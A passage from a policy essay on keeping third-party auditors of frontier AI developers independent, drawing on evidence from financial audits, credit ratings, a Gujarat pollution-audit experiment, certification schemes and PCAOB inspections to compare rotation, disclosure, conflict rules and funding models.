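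Sarbanes-Oxley ordered a study of whether firms should rotate too. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that rotating firms might not be the most efficient way to protect independence, given the extra cost and the new auditor's unfamiliarity with the company. That year, Myers, Myers and Omer found in *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings* that longer relationships, if anything, went with better-quality accounts.

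The evidence for rotating individuals is somewhat better. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data on the corrections auditors made before companies published their accounts. Auditors made more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because someone else was about to see the work.

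*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating auditors to reduce familiarity and capture, but the rotation periods used in finance would take years to have any effect in AI. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, so a five-year limit would not remove anyone until 2033. A two- or three-year limit would have an effect sooner, but auditors would leave just as they had learned how the company works. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter suggests that developers let in several evaluation organizations at once and allow them to publish their disagreements. This would provide a second opinion immediately, if enough qualified organizations exist.

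### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy because it lets the auditor keep the tie. Its best-known critics, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, then estimated the coins' value with a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Volunteers in one group learned that their adviser gained from a high estimate.

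Advisers with this incentive suggested higher values, and they exaggerated even more when the volunteers knew about the incentive. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected, or may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a volunteer who had been warned.

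Unlike these advisers, who risked neither a penalty nor their reputations, auditors sign their reports and may face the same client and regulator again. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009), a later experiment, found that disclosure could reduce bias when the person receiving the advice could punish the adviser. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led many to avoid it.

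Disclosure should therefore work better if it goes to someone who can reject the auditor before the audit begins. Disclosure in the published report comes too late for that, and most readers won't know how much to discount the findings.

AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, relies heavily on disclosure but prohibits some ties. A developer may not control its evaluator organizationally or financially, and payment may not depend on the results. For most other ties, the evaluator has to disclose potential conflicts of interest and complete a checklist. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

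*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out several gaps in the AEF-1 checklist. The checklist covers evaluators' current employment by the developer or a direct competitor, but not a job that ended last month, recent consulting, or a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, expects authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1's questions about shares also leave out some relatives, so evaluators could give their shares to a sister without having to disclose it.

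These gaps have mattered in practice. One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR was discussing a job with the company at the time, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR made the tie public even though the checklist did not cover it. In another case, someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that evaluated the company, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

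Better questions would fix much of this with little effort. The checklist could ask about jobs, consulting and job negotiations within a stated period, and about shares that close relatives own. More questions would not solve the problem of access, though, because every evaluator who hopes to be given access again would give the same answer.

### Few experts, and many with shares

The usual rules are harder to apply to frontier AI because few people can do the work, and training more could take longer than many expect, as Irwin reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026). People with the skills often learned them at a developer, which probably paid them partly in shares. AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, is behind many of the proposals in this field, and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that former OpenAI employees founded it.

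Brundage and colleagues propose different rules for different roles because of the shortage. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the developer and would have to disclose indirect conflicts. Other people on the audit could keep their shares if they disclosed them. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. A public register would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and the auditor would have to justify any departure from normal practice.

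Index funds are a smaller problem. Millions of people own a tiny part of large technology companies through their pensions, and an auditor whose fund has 0.1 percent of its value in a developer has almost nothing to gain from a lenient report. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting existing financial rules, which generally treat diversified funds differently from directly owned shares.

Extending a ban on owning shares in the audited developer to shares in its competitors would leave far fewer auditors available. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people can lead tests for dangerous capabilities, and 60 of them each own shares in one of five developers, with 12 people per developer. A ban that covers only shares in the audited developer leaves 88 people available for each audit, while one that covers shares in any developer leaves the same 40 people for all five.

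But someone with shares in a rival may gain from a harsh report. An organization can have the same conflict of interest. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would assess it from inside, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. AEF-1 would require disclosure of the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

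Two American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing product join the discussion of a medical guideline, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. AI audits could use a similar compromise, in which someone who owns shares in a rival developer can run tests but someone else interprets the results.

### A former employee with unsold shares

Suppose an engineer left a private AI developer's safety team eight months ago and still owns $2 million of the company's shares, which it does not currently let former staff sell. An audit firm proposes the engineer as lead auditor. The financial and platform rules don't cover safety audits of AI developers, but the table shows how they would apply to this engineer if they did.

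| Terms | Could the engineer lead the audit? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and SEC rules | No, because nobody on the team may directly own the client's shares | Selling the shares, and auditing only the period after the engineer left |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Probably not; no specific clause covers an employee's shares or old job, but there is a general ban on conflicts of interest | Selling the shares might be enough |
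| AEF-1 | Probably, if the evaluator discloses the shares; the checklist would miss the old job | Evidence that the developer controls the evaluator |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | No | Selling the shares and completing a cooling-off period; meanwhile, the engineer could do a narrow task as a subcontractor |

Under California's AB 1405, the engineer's old job alone would bar them from the role for another four months. In Illinois, the answer may depend on whether an employee's shares count as the auditor's own financial interest.

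The engineer could sell the shares, but Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies often can't do this at short notice. Anthropic has since gone public, which should make selling easier for its former staff. Putting the shares in a blind trust wouldn't help much, because the engineer would know the trust held them until the trustee could sell. Giving them irrevocably to a charity would remove the financial interest, but few people would give up $2 million to lead an audit.

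Unsold shares can also give the developer power over the auditor. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of former employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI said it had never done so, and it dropped the terms. Even without such terms, a private company may decide which former staff can sell their shares and when. An auditor who holds such shares has to worry about offending the developer as well as about the share price.

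### Strict exclusion or disclosed exceptions

Strictly excluding auditors with ties to a developer could make an audit worse if the remaining auditors are much less capable. Suppose an outsider would find 60 percent of the developer's serious faults and report all of them, while an engineer with ties to the developer would find 85 percent because they know where to look. The engineer would report more faults than the outsider unless their ties led them to leave out more than about 29 percent of what they found. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

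This calculation favors letting the engineer take part but not lead. The lead auditor decides which findings are serious, and that is where a conflict of interest can do the most damage. As a subcontractor, the engineer can contribute the same technical knowledge while someone without shares makes that decision. Readers also have to trust the conclusion, and many would reasonably distrust a favorable report, even an accurate one, from a lead auditor with $2 million at stake.

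Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. The engineer could also protect the developer by not looking very hard, so the lead would have nothing to overrule. To guard against this, the lead could keep the engineer's unedited results and have some of the tests repeated by a specialist from elsewhere, who would be free to add new ones.

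Lawmakers have good reason to ban a few ties outright. Nobody who decides the audit's conclusions should directly own shares in the developer or be negotiating for a job there, and nobody should audit their own work. These bans exclude fairly few people, and a generalist can enforce them. If a specialist used to work for the developer or owns shares in a rival, it is often better to make an exception and disclose it than to appoint someone unqualified.

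Exceptions are easy to justify when experts are scarce. Both the developer and the auditor may want one, so neither should have the power to grant it. The published exception should name the tie, limit the person to a particular task and list who else the audit firm tried to hire. It should expire when the audit ends, so that the firm has to search again the following year.

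## Who should pay the auditor

An auditor that is competent, owns no shares in a developer and receives a fixed fee can still be lenient with the developer to keep next year's contract. Banning fees that depend on the audit's outcome doesn't remove this incentive.

### When leniency pays

An auditor gains from hiding a serious fault when

chance that an honest report loses the client × future fees > chance of detection × penalty

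Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years, for a total of $10 million. If an adverse report brings a 40 percent chance of losing the client, the expected cost of reporting honestly is $4 million. If the penalty for a dishonest report is $20 million, honesty is the better financial choice only when the chance of detection is above 20 percent. The table shows how this threshold changes with the auditor's circumstances. All the figures are invented.

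| Situation | Fees at stake | Penalty | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $4m | $20m | 20% |
| The developer is twice as likely to drop a critical auditor | $8m | $20m | 40% |
| The auditor is small and can't pay more than $5m | $4m | $5m | 80% |
| The developer can neither cancel nor renew the contract | $0 | $20m | Any chance is enough |

The third row is a problem for AI, since many evaluators are small. A regulator can threaten a small firm with a huge fine, but the firm can't pay more than it has. Losing its license would add to the penalty if the firm has other clients. The Illinois act doesn't penalize auditors for bad work, so their main risks would be lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

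An auditor that has to hide the same fault every year risks being caught each time. If a regulator re-examined one in 23 audits at random and always detected leniency in the ones it re-examined, it would have about a 20 percent chance of catching the auditor within five years. The regulator might have only one chance to catch an auditor hiding a fault that affects a single model release.

How easily a lenient auditor can be caught also depends on how specific the law is. If an auditor reports a test that never took place, the test log can expose the lie. But an auditor who calls two days of testing "a serious effort" can defend this as professional judgment. Leniency is harder to prove when a law leaves more to judgment, so it matters more who pays the auditor.

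The condition treats leniency as a deliberate choice, but Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's contracts can also become biased in its favor without realizing it. Penalties do little to deter people who believe their own reports. Removing the financial incentive to please the company should help with both deliberate leniency and unconscious bias.

### An experiment with polluting factories

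The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed the audit system for some factories and left it unchanged for others.

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay an outside auditor every year. The system already had many of the usual safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report.

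Even so, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors were probably skipping measurements. A regulator could watch for similarly low prices in AI audits. If an AAL-2 audit takes about $1 million of work, a price of $50,000 should raise suspicion.

The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 the researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a reformed system, which ran for two years and made four changes.

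- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

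Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The figures below are based on Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all the pollutants they compared.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
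| Violations missing from the auditors' reports | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old system, auditors often reported figures just below the limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, 73 percent of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-check readings. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded this limit, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did.

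Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the reformed plants. Their honesty depended on the terms of the job as well as on who they were. Auditors could still file false reports under a law that tests their skill and checks their shareholdings but doesn't change those terms.

The reforms also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The improvement was mostly in water pollution and was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so moderate polluters had less to fear from an honest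 report.

### The reforms came as a package

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize that change separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If nobody re-checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. Higher pay without monitoring might have made dishonest work more profitable. A legislature that adopted only the central pool shouldn't expect false reports to fall by 80 percent.

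Duflo and colleagues put the package's cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

Re-checking is harder for AI. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. A developer may have changed its model by the time a second team arrives, and no instrument measures whether testers tried hard enough. A law could address the first problem by requiring developers to keep the audited version of the model and the test logs, so that another team can rerun a sample. The second team would still have to judge elicitation, so paying for accuracy would work best for items such as test results and sign-off dates. Paying auditors to agree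 with a second team on matters of judgment might only encourage them to guess what that team will think.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the study, far more than can currently audit a frontier developer. An auditor can learn to sample a factory's wastewater more quickly than they can learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

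### Credit ratings and factory inspections

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, originally charged investors. In the 1970s the largest agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. Moody's switched before Standard & Poor's, so Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase came in bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality.

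Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, and other things about the agencies may have changed at the same time. But the increase occurred in the cases with the most money or the most doubt, as the incentive condition predicts. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

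Evidence from factory audits supports the same conclusion. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Payers were not randomly assigned, and buyers may have been more willing to pay for audits of factories they already distrusted, so payment might not explain the whole difference.

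In all three industries, inspectors were more lenient when the company they inspected paid them. Because this happened in industries that differ from one another, it would probably happen with AI auditors too, even though none of the three is much like frontier AI.

### Five ways to pay for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues discuss several ways to fund audits but recommend none, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. The table compares five.

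| Who pays | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, with no outcome-contingent fee | The company that creates the risk bears the cost, and the system is easy to start | The developer can replace a critical auditor |
| Donors | The auditor has no fees to lose | Donations may not cover regular audits of every developer, and access can still depend on the developer |
| Insurers | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a danger | The insurer pays only part of the cost of a catastrophe |
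| The government, through a public body that tests models itself | The evaluator needs no clients and may have access to secret intelligence | Politicians control its budget and leadership |
| All developers, through a levy that funds assigned auditors | Developers pay but can't choose | It needs enough good auditors and somebody trustworthy to assign them |

Companies that use AI could also pay, especially in regulated fields such as medicine. A hospital wants to know whether a model is safe for its patients. But each hospital has a reason to wait for another to pay, and none has much reason to fund a search for biological weapons risks.

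### When the developer is the customer

Developers already pay some evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for fair market value for its work. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in an organization don't take part in evaluating it.

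Apollo has since become more commercial. In January 2026, it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It had raised money from investors to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents, and was prioritizing companies at the frontier of developing or using those agents.

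A developer that Apollo evaluates might therefore also become a customer for its software. If the software brought in another $3 million a year in the earlier example, an honest report would put $10 million at risk instead of $4 million, and the chance of detection needed would rise from 20 to 50 percent. Apollo keeps its product team separate from its research. It has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. At the time of the announcement, only one of the three board seats was reserved this way, so that director could object to a decision but could not win a vote alone.

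FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, limits its combined income from for-profit developers to 10 percent of its annual revenue, under a policy set out in *We are committed to transparency*. It charges these developers market rates where practical so that donors don't subsidize them. It also keeps the right to publish insights that aren't confidential and has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. However, its non-disclosure agreements often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models.

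The cap means that losing a client would hurt FAR.AI much less, but a mandatory audit system couldn't rely on such a cap. An organization with $20 million in revenue could earn only $2 million from developers, enough for about two AAL-2 audits a year. To do a third, it would have to raise about $9 million more from other sources.

A contract that the developer can neither cancel nor renew would remove most of the fees that depend on what the auditor reports, without a cap. If a law required developers to hire each auditor for a single three-year term, the auditor would not lose the second year's fee by writing a critical report in the first year, or gain a fourth year's fee by writing a favorable one in the third. The auditor might still want to impress other developers, and a regulator would need the power to end the contract if the auditor did poor work. But the rule would take only a sentence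 or two of the statute, and a generalist could enforce it. It is probably the easiest of the available changes to the Illinois model.

### Donations and free credits

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. It lists foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* describes support from a wide range of independent donors as the way METR keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Having many donors means that losing any one of them would not do METR much damage.

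METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it run their models without paying. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), Brundage's institute similarly accepts credits for using frontier developers' models but takes no cash from the developers.

Free model credits are less worrying than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them and needs them mainly to test the developer's own product. But they still have value if the evaluator also uses them for its other research and engineering, as METR does, and a developer that gives them as a favor can stop. If replacing them would cost $1 million a year, the evaluator has a financial reason to avoid writing a harsh report. A law could fix this by requiring developers to supply the credits an audit needs. Evaluators could then pay for any other use, or at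 least publish the value of what they received.

Donations protect an evaluator's income but not its access to unreleased models. For that, it still needs a legal right of access.

Donors could afford some audits. AAL-2 audits of five developers would cost about $5 million a year, but AAL-3 audits of the same developers would cost $5 million each, or $25 million a year, and a foundation can change its priorities at any time. It is also odd to ask charities to pay for safety checks on companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Donations are better suited to developing new tests and examining risks that no client wants to pay for.

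### Insurers

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, because an insurer that underestimates a developer's risk will charge too little and lose money on claims. Unlike a developer, the insurer therefore benefits from learning about problems early. It can also raise the developer's premium or refuse to renew the policy, which gives the developer a reason to fix problems without waiting for a regulator.

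Having insurers pay for audits works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $500,000 a year. If a $2 million audit would halve the risk, it would save the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer wouldn't buy it. But the audit would reduce the expected damage by $5 million a year, so the public would be better off with it.

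Insurers can also leave AI risks out of their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for such exclusions quickly and to require frontier developers that sell to the government to carry explicit coverage for AI risks. That would increase demand for audits, but an insurer might keep the reports to itself for commercial advantage. Insurance seems a better way to pay for checks on common, moderate harms, such as data breaches and faulty code, than on biological weapons risks.

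### Governments as evaluators

A public body that does its own testing has no client to lose. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, which makes it larger than the main private evaluators. Public evaluators can also work with intelligence agencies on weapons risks that a private firm shouldn't know much about.

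But a government may want good news about its AI industry as much as a developer does. The American counterpart of the UK institute is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier.

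In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the US center for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. It could use the money, since its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has lacked a permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months. The director before that lost the job within days of being hired.

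There is no public evidence that anyone has changed any of the center's findings. But the center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without published reports, outsiders can't tell whether the center is working quietly, has too few staff to finish its work, or has found something embarrassing.

The incentive condition applies to the center too, although the pressure comes through careers and budgets instead of fees. A director whom the president can dismiss at any time has more to lose from an unwelcome report than one with a fixed five-year term. Lawmakers could also fund the center for several years at a time, require it to publish its results by a deadline, and have it send the full versions to Congress and the White House at the same time. These protections wouldn't stop a determined president, but they would make interference easier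 to notice.

Even a well-protected public body shouldn't be the only evaluator. If it were, one political decision could end outside testing of every developer. It would be more useful alongside private auditors, doing the most secret work and repeating some of their tests.

### A levy with assigned auditors

A levy would come closest to the Gujarat reforms. Each large developer would pay into a common fund in proportion to its revenue, and an independent body would use the fund to hire an auditor for each developer. If the five developers in the earlier example had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.025 percent would raise the $25 million a year needed for their AAL-3 audits.

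The hardest part is choosing who assigns the auditors. An industry association would answer to the developers, who could press it to pick lenient auditors or keep the fund small. A government department could come under the same political pressure as CAISSI. A board whose members serve fixed terms would be safer, particularly if the legislature set the levy rate in law so that the board didn't have to ask for money every year.

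The developer should also be able to object to an assigned auditor on stated grounds, such as owning shares in a rival or having poor computer security, and the board should decide whether the objection is valid. The developer should not choose from a short list of three, because developers would tend to pick the most lenient auditor, and auditors would soon learn that leniency gets them picked.

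Random assignment is less useful when there are few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organizations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety probably employed only a few hundred people full time. If only two teams can test for biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, only one team is eligible. The board could instead randomly assign only the lead auditor, who needs broader and more common skills, and let the lead hire specialists with money from the fund. The specialists' pay would then depend on the lead rather than the developer.

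An assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee may also become lazy. The rule that stops developers from dismissing an auditor for being too critical also stops a conscientious developer from dismissing one that misses obvious faults. The Gujarat experiment also repeated some of the work and paid auditors more for accuracy, so a levy without re-checks would leave out something that may have been essential. A tenth of the $25 million would pay for about two repeat audits a year at AAL-2 prices, or for smaller checks on all five developers.

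A levy is probably the best long-term way to pay for mandatory audits, but it would take time to set up and wouldn't work well until more auditors are available. In the meantime, developers could pay under fixed, non-renewable contracts, while donors and governments fund evaluators that don't need the developers' business.

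## Who admits, inspects and removes auditors

A board that assigns auditors to developers needs a list of firms to assign. Somebody has to decide which firms go on the list, check their work, and remove those that do it badly. Financial auditing and product certification have done this for decades, with mixed results.

### Four forms of admission

Lawmakers can admit auditors through registration, certification, accreditation or licensing.

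| Form | What it checks | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who the auditor is, and often little else | Selling the service without being on the list, if the law says so | California's register of AI auditors |
| Certification | Whether a person, process or management system meets set requirements | Claiming the certificate without having earned it | A personal credential in AI auditing |
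| Accreditation | Whether an organization is competent and impartial enough for a particular kind of check | Claiming to be accredited; anyone may still do the work unless a law or customer insists | A national body's approval of a certification company |
| Licensing | Whatever the law demands, usually including skill | Doing the work without a license | The verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act |

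California will bar unregistered firms from auditing, but its check on firms that register is too light to keep out unskilled ones. Accreditation involves a more demanding check, but a firm that fails it can usually carry on selling audits.

"Registration" can also mean different things in different countries. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "professional registration" to mean that an authority has judged a person's skills, knowledge and experience against a professional standard. Registration in this sense is much closer to licensing a doctor than to filling in California's form.

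### Through the accreditation chain

A British audit firm that wants to certify AI developers under ISO/IEC 42001, the technical standard for AI management systems, applies to the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the country's accreditation body. Accreditation bodies in other countries review UKAS's work.

UKAS assesses the firm against a general standard for certifiers, partly by watching the firm's auditors at work. In September 2025 UKAS was doing this in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation and 12 more were working through their applications. The seven were established certification and compliance companies, such as BSI and Intertek, rather than organizations that test frontier models.

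Accreditation bodies can also use ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025 to add requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. Under this standard, each auditor must have:

- education to about university level
- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work on AI
- 24 hours of training in auditing
- ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years

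A machine learning researcher could meet the last two requirements in a few weeks if an experienced auditor agreed to supervise. An IT auditor would need the year of AI work but could spend it on customer-service chatbots. Neither would have to show they can tell a harmless model from one that is hiding an ability.

The independence rules are stricter. A certifier can't advise its client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it can't do the client's internal audits under any name. The Illinois act has no such specific ban on auditors reviewing their own work. Certifiers may bring in individual outside experts but can't outsource the work. A certifier could hire a virologist for a week, for example, but apparently couldn't pay a specialist testing organization to take over the biological part of an audit.

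Before the audit, the client must say whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client provides access. This is a good rule for a voluntary certificate, because a company that refuses doesn't get one. Under a mandatory audit law, the rule would also need a penalty for refusing, or a developer could avoid an audit by withholding material.

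The auditors then read the company's documents and check whether staff follow them. Someone with the same technical competence reviews their report before the certifier decides whether to issue a certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

### What the certificate does not show

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI and that the auditors found it in working order. It does not show that any model is safe, and the auditors could finish the audit without anyone prompting a model.

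ISO/IEC 42006 partly guards against this misunderstanding. Each certificate must state that it does not authorize the company to label its products, processes or services. It must also identify the company's "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company has chosen to apply. Customers need to read that statement to know what the certificate covers, though probably few will.

### A certifier that missed a fraud

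The certificate is also only as reliable as the evidence the company shows the certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company authorized to assess medical devices under EU law, had approved PIP's quality system. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

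TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. It never tested an implant or examined the company's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Better accreditation might therefore not have helped, since an accreditation body mainly checks whether a certifier follows the required procedure. EU law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years.

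AI auditors could make the comparison that TÜV Rheinland didn't. If a developer's chips ran for 10 million hours and its declared training runs account for only 6 million, the auditor should ask what the chips were doing for the other 4 million. Brundage and colleagues leave full accounting for computing power to AAL-3, so audits under a law that requires only AAL-1 or AAL-2 would probably miss a hidden training run. It is easier to arrange an unannounced check, in which an auditor with access to the developer's systems could pick a random hour and confirm that the model the public was using at that time was the one in the test log.

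### How the PCAOB inspects financial auditors

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit American public companies. The board inspects firms with 100 or more such clients every year and those with fewer at least once every three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

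Inspectors review only some of a firm's audits. They choose most because they seem risky and a few at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The most serious finding is a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still have been correct. Similarly, an AI auditor who approved a biology test without checking which model the developer had tested would have done a deficient audit, even if it turned out to be the right model.

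Ho and Flook give these deficiency rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Because inspectors look for problems, these figures probably overstate how often the firms' audits are deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

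Other firms did worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found faults in about half of the audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms, and in 39 percent of all audits inspected in 2024. The figure for audits of brokerage firms in 2025 was 66 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). These auditors are licensed accountants with detailed standards and decades of practice, so admission alone is not a reason to expect good work from AI auditors.

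### Better audits or a weaker inspector?

The combined rate for the four largest firms (the Big Four) fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of a random drop that large at one in 14,000. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

The blog's author suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. A firm sees its inspection report in draft and has 30 days to object, after which the PCAOB can remove findings. The firm can then ask the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, to review what remains. These steps are private, and the author admits to speculating. Some evidence points the other way. In 2025, months before a new chair took office, the PCAOB's acting chair was already predicting lower rates from the inspections then under way, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large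 audit firms this year* (2025). But the acting chair couldn't yet say how much lower, and the author's suspicion rests on the size of the drop.

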